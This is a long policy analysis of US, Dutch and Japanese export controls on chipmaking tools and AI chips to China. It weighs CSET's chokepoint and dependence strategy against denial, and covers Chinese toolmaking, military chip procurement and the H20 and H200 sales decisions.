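Multiple patterning splits a pattern across several exposures, which lets a fab draw finer lines than one exposure allows. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so costs and defects increase. Immersion machines can make chips down to 7 nanometres with this method, but Khan and colleagues judged that mass production at 5 nanometres required EUV.

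EUV machines meet all the conditions in the endnote. One machine has about 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and 2 kilometres of hosing. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML to help pay for its EUV research, because their own progress depended on it. China's main lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), said it had built a 90-nanometre machine, but Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production, and most of SMEE's machines were used for chip packaging.

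Instead of lithography machines, chipmakers can use electron-beam tools, which draw equally fine patterns directly on the wafer without a photomask. These tools are far too slow to make chips for phones or data centres, but they could make small numbers of military chips, so Khan wanted governments to keep controlling them as well.

ASML in turn depends on suppliers elsewhere. Its EUV machines need special light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, and Khan recommended that the United States and Germany make sure exports of these to China were controlled. In a March 2021 study of Chinese toolmaking, CSET again recommended controlling the components so that Chinese companies could not shorten years of work by importing them.

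The US government had identified EUV as a target before CSET opened. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Netherlands embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019, according to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*. ASML's Dutch licence to export EUV machines to China expired on 30 June 2019, before the company had shipped one, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. CSET's map appeared in January 2021, so it cannot have been the source of this policy. The map put EUV into a wider scheme and made a case for also restricting immersion machines, which ASML could still sell to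 China.

### Why the United States needed Japan and the Netherlands

In an appendix to his policy brief, Khan listed the smallest group of countries that could close each chokepoint. The Netherlands could withhold EUV machines on its own. Withholding immersion machines required both the Netherlands and Japan. Atomic layer etching tools required the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom to act together, and advanced ion implanters, which embed impurities in silicon to change how it conducts electricity, required the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The United States could act alone only on design software and the designs of some processors, and not on any type of chipmaking equipment on the list.

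When several countries can supply an item, each has a reason to wait for the others to restrict exports first. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan both made immersion lithography machines, so if only one country had banned their sale to China, the other country's company could have taken that whole market. In a brief on multilateral controls, CSET therefore advised the United States to work with both countries to bar exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

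The United States nevertheless acted alone in October 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in March 2023, gives two reasons. Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment because they expected controls, and Washington wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs before asking them to. CSIS called this a gamble. By its estimate, China would probably have needed decades to replace the American tools on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Companies in those countries had avoided making some types of tool because competing with the Americans was unprofitable, and having the Chinese market to themselves could have changed that.

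CSIS also reported that the October rule covered 11 types of advanced equipment with no foreign substitute. This is consistent with Khan's list of the countries with companies in each broad category, because those companies might build a substitute in time even if none was on sale in 2022.

No existing agreement offered an easy way to bring the allies in. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list covers lithography machines that use light shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Its formula for feature size multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture, a measure of how sharply the lens focuses, which is 1.35 on an immersion machine:

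193 × 0.35 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

Immersion machines fall just outside the list because its formula does not account for multiple patterning. Members can change the list only by consensus, and one of them, Russia, had made clear that it would veto reforms.

The three governments negotiated outside Wassenaar instead. President Biden met the Dutch and Japanese prime ministers separately in January 2023, and later that month their officials came to Washington for talks led by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Fortune (2023) reported that a White House spokesman would not say whether there was a deal on chips. The Diplomat (2023) dates the agreement to 27 January, after months of American lobbying. The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* reported that the Dutch and Japanese shared the Americans' worry that foreign competitors would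 take their place in China. Its source said the deal put at least some restrictions on DUV machines.

The governments published no text of their agreement, but sources told CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from selling replacements for American tools. Each country wrote its own rules. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, almost a year after the American controls. Japan required licences for 23 types of technology. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* points out that neither country named China as a target. CSIS found substantial gaps between the allied controls and the American ones. In its March 2025 *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, it still considered the international export control system too slow and inflexible for this kind of measure.

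### The maps that other groups drew

Several groups besides CSET studied the supply chain, and those in Washington mostly agreed about lithography. In its final report, published in March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, recommended that the United States work with Japan and the Netherlands towards a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, especially EUV and ArF immersion machines. The commission expected this to make it hard for Chinese companies to repair or replace the machines they already had, which would limit their production at 16 nanometres and below.

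In 2023, CSIS tried to work out the secret terms of the allied agreement, using the NSCAI's recommendation and a passage from CSET's map as evidence of what the three governments had agreed to restrict. CSIS added knowledge of the industry and of Dutch law, but its account of lithography does not independently confirm CSET's because it relies partly on CSET's work.

Researchers in Berlin mapped the supply chain in a similar way but for different purposes. In 2020 the think tank then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published *The Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a primer by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Nurzat Baisakova. They stressed that every region, including the United States, depended on others to make advanced chips. In 2021 Kleinhans and John Lee of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, mapped China's chip industry and considered competitiveness and supply resilience as well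 as security. CNAS had worked with MERICS and a Japanese institute on *Common Code*, a 2020 proposal for an alliance of democracies that would reorganise supply chains and protect key technologies.

The Berlin researchers and CSET viewed the industry in much the same way, and CSET's policy brief also has an appendix on American reliance on Chinese raw materials. They differed mainly in what they wanted to know. Looking for weaknesses in every country, rather than only in China, shows where China could retaliate as well as where others could apply pressure to it.

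### Whether a chokepoint survives its use

The most serious objection to this approach is that using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to remove it. Farrell and Newman expected this in 2019, arguing that countries remain in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They pointed out that when Washington first cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. CSIS analysts made the case more strongly in November 2024, writing that broad unilateral controls had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools.

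CSET's March 2021 study listed five things that could speed up Chinese toolmaking, including subsidies, imported components, experienced engineers returning from abroad, and cooperation with fabs. A new machine needs years of testing and feedback from a chipmaker before it is fast and reliable enough for mass production, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find chipmakers willing to help. A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to spend years fixing a local machine. When export controls block that purchase, they give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked.

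China also had plenty of room to shift its chip subsidies towards the chokepoints. By Khan's figures, only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion had gone to tools and materials, while fabs had received 65 percent.

A chokepoint can also move to another country. In May 2022, five months before the October rule, CSET published *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a study of where American toolmakers build their machines. Applied Materials said half of its manufacturing was in Singapore, and its American competitors KLA and Lam Research had invested heavily in factories abroad. The companies had mostly gone abroad for reasons that predated the controls, such as being near their customers in East Asia, but they were following export policy closely. An ordinary unilateral control does not stop a machine that ships from Singapore. The FDPR can stop it, but it also encourages manufacturers to design American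 technology out of their products. CSET advised the government to avoid unilateral controls on equipment and to set up a new multilateral system.

Chinese fabs also had time to stockpile, since they began buying before the October rule and the allied rules came much later. China accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's revenue when Khan wrote his brief, and for nearly half of its machine sales in the first half of 2024. By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's total sales was back to roughly 16 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Lithography machines last for many years, so those purchases will weaken the controls for a long time, although the machines still need parts and servicing.

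China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), soon used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported in July 2022 that it had found one in equipment for mining Bitcoin. In September 2023 it found another in a Huawei phone. Khan had written in January 2021, when SMIC's best process was 14 nanometres, that the loss of EUV would limit China to 7 nanometres. SMIC reached that limit faster than many people in Washington expected. The Dutch government had not yet restricted immersion machines, so SMIC's success is better evidence of that gap in the controls than of a failure to block EUV. Many commentators nonetheless treated the Huawei phone as proof that the controls had failed.

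### Chinese toolmaking in 2026

In July 2026 news came out that a state-backed Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, had started making immersion machines. The first buyers are SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

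The machines are real progress, but they do not yet refute that forecast. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered five, which customers were still testing in their fabs. By comparison, ASML sells more than a hundred immersion machines a year. SMEE had planned to introduce a comparable machine by 2021 or 2022, so China's own timetable slipped by about four years. Khan had expected SMEE's version to process less than a third as many wafers per hour as the leading machines. If Aishengna's is similar, a fab would need at least three to replace one of ASML's.

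The new machine prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could in principle reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning. That requires very precise alignment between exposures, which a machine good enough for 28-nanometre chips may not achieve. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for the first viable Chinese machine at 7 nanometres. James also reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use. A fab with Chinese lithography machines would therefore still need foreign chemicals, mostly Japanese, and the allies could withhold those too.

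Progress on components has been faster, if SMEE's figures are right. In November 2026 the company said that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The rest may include the components that are hardest to make, and the figure does not measure how well the Chinese ones perform. Still, CSET had hoped that controls on components would slow Chinese toolmakers for years, and a share this high would leave those controls far fewer components to restrict.

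EUV remains much further away. One analyst compared China's EUV technology to ASML's in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). Chipmakers began mass production with ASML's EUV machines around 2019, so at the same pace China would reach that stage in about 15 years. It could go faster, because its engineers know that the method works and it can hire people who have worked on it. In 2021, Khan estimated that it would take at least a decade, and nothing so far contradicts that.

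The objection is right about China's incentives, but it barely addresses how fast China can develop its own tools. China was subsidising its chip industry before the United States restricted any of these tools, so restraint would not have preserved the American and allied lead indefinitely. The Dutch government has withheld EUV machines since 2019, longer than it has withheld any immersion machine, yet China is still furthest behind in EUV. How hard a machine is to build seems to matter more than how long China has had a reason to build it.

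## Keeping China dependent or cutting it off

A government that withholds chipmaking tools from China still has to decide whether to allow sales of finished chips. It can keep allowing them so that it can cut off harmful users such as weapons laboratories, which is a dependence strategy, or block them as well, which is a denial strategy. The October 2022 rule applied denial to the most advanced AI chips, whereas CSET's published work up to 2021 had recommended dependence.

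### What CSET recommended

In February 2020 Flynn warned against broad controls on chips unless strict controls on chipmaking tools came first, because a country that can buy the tools but not the chips has a strong incentive to make its own. Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used Chinese-designed ones. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, and Chinese companies earned hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

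Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) built a strategy on this reasoning. Khan and Flynn wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse China any lithography machine that could make chips at 45 nanometres or below, along with other advanced tools. The machines China already had would gradually wear out without foreign repairs. They estimated that China's share of the world's fab capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Measured in transistors instead of wafers, which gives more weight to advanced chips, China's share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

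China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could choose their customers. Khan and Flynn wanted these countries to keep selling chips for peaceful commercial uses but refuse sales to the Chinese military and state surveillance agencies. They advised against wider controls on chips until the controls on tools had reduced what Chinese fabs could make.

The 0.2 percent figure assumes China would lose every production line at 45 nanometres and below. That would have required the allies to act quickly and to stop repairs as well as sales, which they did not do.

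CSET's brief on multilateral controls recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan on tools, and with South Korea and Taiwan on keeping chips from the Chinese government and others who might misuse them. CSET thought Taiwan might be reluctant because its companies sell so much to China.

In January 2021 Khan published the fullest version of the strategy. He wanted tight controls on tools, but advised the allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses".

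### Khan's decision tree

Khan arranged his options under three goals. The first is to slow the construction of Chinese fabs. The second, a fallback if the first fails or proves politically impossible, is to slow the improvement of Chinese chip design. If either succeeds, China still needs foreign chips or designs, and the allies can pursue the third goal of controlling who gets the chips.

| Goal | Option | What the allies control | When they use it |
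|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fabs | 1A | Lithography machines | If the Netherlands and Japan agree |
| | 1B | Other advanced chipmaking tools | If the Netherlands refuses |
| | 1C | Both | If all the necessary countries join |
| | 2 | Photomasks, photoresists and mask-making machines | In addition to option 1 |
| | 3 | Design software that supports Chinese fabs | Alongside options 1 and 2 |
| Slow design | 4A, 4B | Design software and licensed designs for Chinese designers | If the first goal fails |
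| | 5 | Technical files that describe how leading fabs make chips | If the first goal fails |
| Control chips | 6A | Chips from American, Taiwanese and South Korean fabs | Once China depends on imports |
| | 6B | Chips made abroad with American or allied tools or software | If the countries with fabs will not cooperate |
| | 6C | Chips made abroad from American or British designs | Instead of 6A and 6B, or with them |
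| | 7 | Designs sent to fabs in China | If China has advanced fabs but cannot design advanced chips |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing | Alongside option 6 |

Khan called a lithography-only policy simple and precise, because each machine serves a known range of nodes and the rest of a fab's production line is useless without one. He saw two advantages in restricting other tools as well. By restricting its own companies' tools, the United States would give the Dutch and Japanese a reason to restrict theirs. China would also have to replace many kinds of machine at once instead of spending all its money on lithography.

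He was much more cautious about design software. Much of it runs on the customer's own computers, where piracy is easy, and controls would hurt the American companies that sell it. He therefore kept most of these controls in reserve. If the first two goals both fail, China can design and make its own advanced chips, and refusing to sell it American ones achieves little.

Khan proposed extra scrutiny for AI chips. Exporters would report the buyers, types and quantities. Governments could then restrict purchases by military projects, and by developers whose unsafe or unethical AI work might set off a race to the bottom on safety. The proposal fell far short of an embargo, because sales would go ahead unless officials found a reason to stop them.

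### What the controls would cost industry

The cost of controlling tools depends on the node at which the controls begin. Khan estimated how much gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods) American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers would lose. Chinese spending on fab equipment was expected to be $13.2 billion in 2021, with about $12.5 billion going to companies in the three countries. At a margin of 45 percent, they would lose $5.6 billion a year if the allies cut off every fab in China. Assuming that sales would take two years to recover, Khan put the total loss at $11.2 billion. He then divided this loss among ranges of nodes according to each range's share of the spending.

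| Controls apply to fabs at or below | Cost of the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips | Toolmakers' lost margin over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $920 million |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | Minimal |

Khan thought that controls starting at 28 or 16 nanometres would stay effective longer than the bolder option of 45. Starting at 16 instead of 28 reduces the industry's loss by about 85 percent but lets China make much better chips. He suggested that governments give affected companies research funding equal to their lost margin, partly to persuade allies to join.

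The two-year recovery is an assumption, and the estimated loss would double if recovery took four years. But the figures count sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, many of which Khan wanted to exempt, and this makes the estimate too high.

Khan expected toolmakers to recover because the world would need the same number of chips wherever companies made them. If China built fewer fabs, other countries would build more and buy the tools. Chipmakers can't replace lost Chinese customers in this way. Khan gave no total cost for a ban on chips, but he feared that broad controls could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry. Nvidia earned 24 percent of its revenue in China, and Intel 27 percent.

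He also compared the $15 billion a year that China spent on subsidies with Chinese private spending on American and allied chips, which he put in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If a ban sent even part of that private spending to Chinese companies, it would help them more than the state did. In an endnote, he gives an estimate of less than $100 billion a year for the chips China uses itself rather than exports in other products. A figure near $100 billion would still be more than six times the subsidies.

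### One buyer under Khan's plan

Under Khan's plan, the hypothetical Shenzhen company that rents out computing power would probably get the 1,000 GPUs that BIS would refuse it under the October 2022 rule. The seller would report the order, and the sale would go ahead because the company rents its chips to online retailers. The controls on tools would affect the company only indirectly, by keeping Chinese fabs from making an equivalent chip, so it would have to keep buying American designs made in Taiwan.

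Suppose American officials later learn that the company has also rented computing power to a missile institute. They could add the company to the Entity List and use the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC's chips from reaching it. The company would have no good Chinese substitute for those chips, so it would have a strong reason to drop the institute before being listed. If it tried to rent chips from an American cloud provider instead, option 8 would require the provider to check the company's identity and purpose for purchases above a certain size.

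However, the officials could not take back the first 1,000 chips, which would keep working for years. The company's dependence on American suppliers gives officials power over its next order, and that power is most useful when chips improve quickly and customers need to replace them. The officials would also first have to find out about the missile institute.

### The argument and its weakest premise

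The case for dependence rests on five premises:

1. The United States and its allies can stop China from making advanced chips by withholding tools.
2. Chinese users will then keep buying foreign chips, because older ones are poor substitutes.
3. Governments can tell harmful users from harmless ones, and can stop chips from passing between them.
4. Chips that stay with harmless users do little damage to American security.
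5. A ban on all chip sales would cost American industry more than it gained, and would pay for Chinese replacements.

Khan had a precedent for the first premise in the Soviet Union, which was eight to nine years behind in chips. In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the lag would have been a decade longer without Western technology. But the Soviet Union had managed to acquire more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. Controls on tools can therefore matter a great deal, but only if governments enforce them.

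The third premise is the weakest, because an advanced chip works equally well in a bank and in a weapons laboratory, and the buyer knows far more than the seller about how it will be used. Khan cited an estimate that the US Defense Department uses less than 1 percent of the world's chips, and thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. Such a small share supports the case for dependence, since a general ban hits many civilians to reach a few military users. It also makes screening harder, because a military that needs so few chips can get them through a few small suppliers.

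#### Phytium

A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), found that a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center used processors from Phytium, a Chinese company that had seemed to be an ordinary commercial customer. Phytium designs processors for servers and personal computers. It used American design software, and TSMC made its chips in Taiwan. A major general runs the centre, which former US officials and outside researchers described as heavily involved in work on hypersonic weapons. Designers of these weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have to test hundreds or thousands of combinations of shape, heat and drag, and simulation is much cheaper than physical tests.

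The centre's scientists had published papers in 2018 and 2019 that named the Phytium chips. The papers do not discuss weapons; officials and analysts drew the link to hypersonic missiles in what they said about the centre. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip, the Taiwanese company that handled the last stage of its design work, promising that its chips were not for military use. TSMC said it knew of no military use of the chips.

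American officials had reason to be suspicious long before 2021. The aerodynamics centre had been on the Entity List since 1999. A national supercomputing centre run by a military university co-founded Phytium in 2014, and the US Commerce Department added both the supercomputing centre and the university to the list in 2015. Phytium itself stayed off the list, so its suppliers could legally keep serving it.

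On 8 April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap with *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, which named Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight. It set a presumption of denial for licence applications to export to them. TSMC reportedly suspended Phytium's orders. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, Phytium then had to supply its customers from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese fabs could not yet make in bulk.

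Both sides can use this case. Once officials acted, Phytium lost its supplier and had no good replacement, as Khan's plan requires. But they took years to act against a company whose founders included an organisation already on their list. A private company with no military shareholders would have been much harder to find.

#### The Chinese military's purchases of AI chips

For CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues went through 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for AI chips and could identify 97 individual chips. Four American companies, Nvidia, Intel, Xilinx and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them. The researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips, which fits Khan's second premise.

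Fedasiuk and colleagues identified seven suppliers, all of them intermediaries and none on a US list of restricted users. They concluded that probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence from any government. They compared action against individual suppliers to whack-a-mole, since new suppliers can easily replace those that officials list. The military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which had bought American chips themselves.

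The numbers are small; OpenAI used roughly 100 times as many chips to train GPT-3 in 2020. Published contracts also leave out secret purchases, so the study cannot show how many chips the military had. It does show that the lists in force in 2020 missed ordinary, openly advertised purchases. It is weaker evidence that screening can never work, because sellers had little reason to investigate buyers when neither the chips nor the suppliers were restricted.

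CSET's position does not fit neatly into either strategy. It judged that controls on particular users were probably insufficient and proposed new ones based on the chips' technical features. But it rejected an embargo, which it thought would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. Fedasiuk told the news site FedScoop, in an interview posted by CSET, that controls of this kind would give BIS more freedom to stop problematic sales. The article also described a version in which governments would identify the chips that matter for AI and then screen each buyer before export. This would have kept Khan's distinction between users, but officials would have decided before the chips left the factory.

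#### What later procurement records add

Later studies cast doubt on the third premise. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. An official who looked only for state-owned defence companies would have missed most of them.

Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from China's government and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study for WireScreen, which gathers data on Chinese businesses. Costello traced a network of 374 companies, some of them shell companies, and found that suppliers often hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese. Military buyers also turned to companies that rent out computing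 power, like the imagined one in Shenzhen.

These records are also evidence against denial. They show military buyers still seeking Nvidia chips years after the October 2022 rule, and Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages without stopping access. But many of the documents are only requests. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* counted 540 requests for specific models made between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 or A800, and noted that the records do not show whether controlled chips arrived. Denial at least spares officials from judging each Chinese buyer, though they still have to find smugglers and resellers in other countries.

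The fourth premise also has a problem. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found that Chinese military units were asking for systems built on commercial AI models, including DeepSeek's, which the company had trained on American-designed chips. One request, in August 2025, was for a system that could translate, extract information and analyse flight paths, and another was for software to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Screening cannot prevent this, even if every chip stays with the civilian company that bought it, because the military obtains the trained model.

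How much this matters is uncertain. McFaul and Bresnick, both CSET researchers, acknowledge that public documents do not show the scale of military use, and many of the documents require Chinese technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military cannot rely on American chips. At least some of the military still wants them, since one of its laboratories asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100s in May 2025. Chinese military units can also download openly released American models, so cutting off China's chip supply would not completely deny them capable AI.

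### The Treasury and the White House

Officials in the Biden administration faced the same choice in 2021 and 2022. The US Treasury argued for keeping China dependent on American chips, while the White House favoured tighter restrictions. In January 2023, after the White House had prevailed, CNAS (2023) made a similar case for dependence, arguing that the power to deny China advanced chips was growing more valuable and that the United States should keep China dependent so that it could use this power when necessary. Once the United States cut China off, it could no longer use the threat of doing so as leverage.

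The White House made its position public in September 2022, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. If that is the goal, selling advanced chips even to harmless companies works against it, because those companies strengthen China's whole AI industry, and better screening of buyers would not prevent that.

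Another commentary from CNAS (2023) described the October rule as a bet that weakening China now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. It also warned that American chokepoints would become vulnerable over time. Waiting is therefore risky, because China may be able to make its own chips by the time Washington wants to use its leverage. But the threat of cutting China off also becomes stronger as AI developers need more chips. The best time to act depends on which change is faster, which officials in 2022 could not know.

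### Selling China the H20 and the H200

The Trump administration revived the argument for dependence in July 2025, when it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with an earlier rule, but the administration had blocked its sale in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but wanted to sell enough of the fourth-best to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

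In December 2025 the administration opened a path to licences for the H200, which was Nvidia's best chip until the Blackwell generation and has more than six times the H20's processing power. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the rule limits exports to China to half of sales to American customers, or an estimated 890,000 chips, including comparable ones from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

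Lutnick and Khan agreed that China would have less reason to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones, but they wanted China to be dependent for different reasons. Khan wanted the US to be able to refuse particular users, so the threat to stop selling had to be believable. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American products, and a believable threat would give them good reason to look for other suppliers.

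The two versions also differ over which chips to sell. Khan would have let civilian companies buy the most advanced ones, subject to reporting and to controls on harmful users. Officials in 2025 withheld the best chips from everyone in China and also limited the total number of H200s. A Chinese online retailer therefore faces stricter limits than under Khan's plan, but a military buyer may face looser ones in practice, because IAPS judged that officials cannot feasibly control who ends up using the chips and that sales would therefore help prohibited military users too.

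Nvidia agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and President Trump announced a 25 percent share for the H200. Khan had wanted governments to avoid using export controls for purely economic purposes, though he suggested offering looser controls on tools if China ended its chip subsidies. In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick noted reports that restrictions on compute might be part of the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping the following month.

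Khan's plan also depended on controlling tools first. By 2025 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted the most advanced ones, but Chinese fabs had already reached 7 nanometres and Huawei was selling its own AI chips. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* cited a forecast that Huawei would make millions of chips in 2026. The first goal in Khan's tree had partly failed. Sales of the H200 can still take customers from Huawei, but the threat to stop those sales is weaker than it would have been in 2021.

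Critics doubt that sales can keep China dependent. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* compares the argument for sales with the 1999 arguments for opening trade with China, and holds that China admits foreign companies only until it has acquired their technology. By contrast, Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* predicts that Chinese AI companies will keep training on American chips, at least in the short term. It reports that ByteDance and Alibaba use them in data centres outside China, which is the kind of access that Khan's option 8 was meant to control. Both views could be right, since China may depend on American chips now while it develops replacements.

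The H200 decision opened the Chinese market only partly. In July 2026 the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* from C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, reported that the United States still denied licences to export the highest-performance chips to China unless an approved exception applied. It also reported that China continued to get restricted chips through smuggling and resale. The administration had by then clarified that sellers need a licence to supply controlled chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The 890,000 figure is a ceiling on H200-class exports, so it does not show how many China has received. Actual sales also depend on Beijing, which has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips.

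## How large a lead the United States should seek

Whether the United States should sell China a particular chip depends partly on how far behind it wants China to be. For years Washington used a sliding scale. It tried to stay a fixed distance ahead, and let China buy better technology as American technology improved. In March 2021 the NSCAI proposed an official goal of staying at least two generations ahead in microelectronics. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan called for the largest possible lead instead.

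### The sliding scale and the two-generation goal

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that US officials in practice tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best chip manufacturing. GAO counted a reduction of about 28 percent in feature size as one generation. After two generations, features are about half as wide (0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52), so nearly four times as many transistors fit in the same area.

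The regulations never mentioned this aim. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State told GAO that it was not their policy, although Commerce conceded in its comments that it kept certain exports of chipmaking equipment two generations behind the state of the art. The practice was not working. China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986, but by 2002 the gap was two years or less and its best commercial fabs were one generation behind. No other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement worried about China buying these tools. Since 1987, the US government had not completed a study of whether foreign companies sold equivalent tools.

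The NSCAI wanted to turn this informal practice into stated policy, according to the Reuters report *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, published in The Financial Express. It also proposed a 40 percent tax credit for chipmaking tools to speed up American progress, and an NSCAI official told Reuters that the main strategy was to "run faster" than China. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) included a draft executive order stating that controls should slow competitors, not stop them. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could make the United States less competitive.

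The commission's proposed controls on tools might have produced a larger lead than its goal required. They were meant to make it difficult to produce chips at 16 nanometres and below, when TSMC was already making 5-nanometre chips. That is a gap of at least three generations, counting 10 and 7 nanometres as the steps between.

### Sullivan's speech

Sullivan (2022) abandoned the sliding scale in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, three weeks before the October rule. He argued that because advanced logic and memory chips are foundational, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also cited that year's controls on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, a more ambitious purpose than the NSCAI's.

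Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, described the new aim as extending "absolute advantage". In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a public event, he also limited that aim, saying it made no sense to restrict a technology that China could copy almost overnight or that a company in another country would sell instead.

Under a sliding scale, officials raise the permitted level whenever better chips appear. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead differs mainly in that officials leave the level fixed, so the gap grows with each new generation unless China closes it by its own efforts.

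### Why two generations no longer seemed enough

In an October 2022 interview with Schneider, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, the former BIS official Kevin Wolf called the speech transformational. Since the Cold War, he explained, export controls had mostly looked for a direct link between an item and a weapon, such as resistance to radiation or a frequency used in military radar. Sullivan wanted to control ordinary commercial chips because so much military technology depends on them. This is a reason to control chips, but it does not establish how large the US lead should be.

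The belief that AI improves with scale gives some support for seeking a lead of more than two generations. If capability depends on total compute, a developer can compensate for older chips by buying more of them. A two-generation lead then only raises the developer's costs, which a determined government may be willing to pay.

The argument for a larger lead is also based on the assumption that small early differences in compute will compound. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and serve more customers, then spend the revenue on more chips. Suppose one country starts with twice as much compute as another and triples it every year, while the other multiplies its own by 2.5. After five years the lead is 2 × (3/2.5)^5, or about five to one. But if both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the lead stays at two to one. The evidence that an early lead raises the leader's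 growth rate is much weaker than the evidence for scaling.

Sullivan did not mention scaling laws in the speech. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that officials had been following scaling laws closely before the 2022 controls. This fits Buchanan's recollection that the early results persuaded him and others who joined the administration. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who led BIS at the time, gave the broader reason that AI would drive the future of military operations. Scaling probably influenced the decision, but China's military-civil fusion policy and the experience with Russia also supported it.

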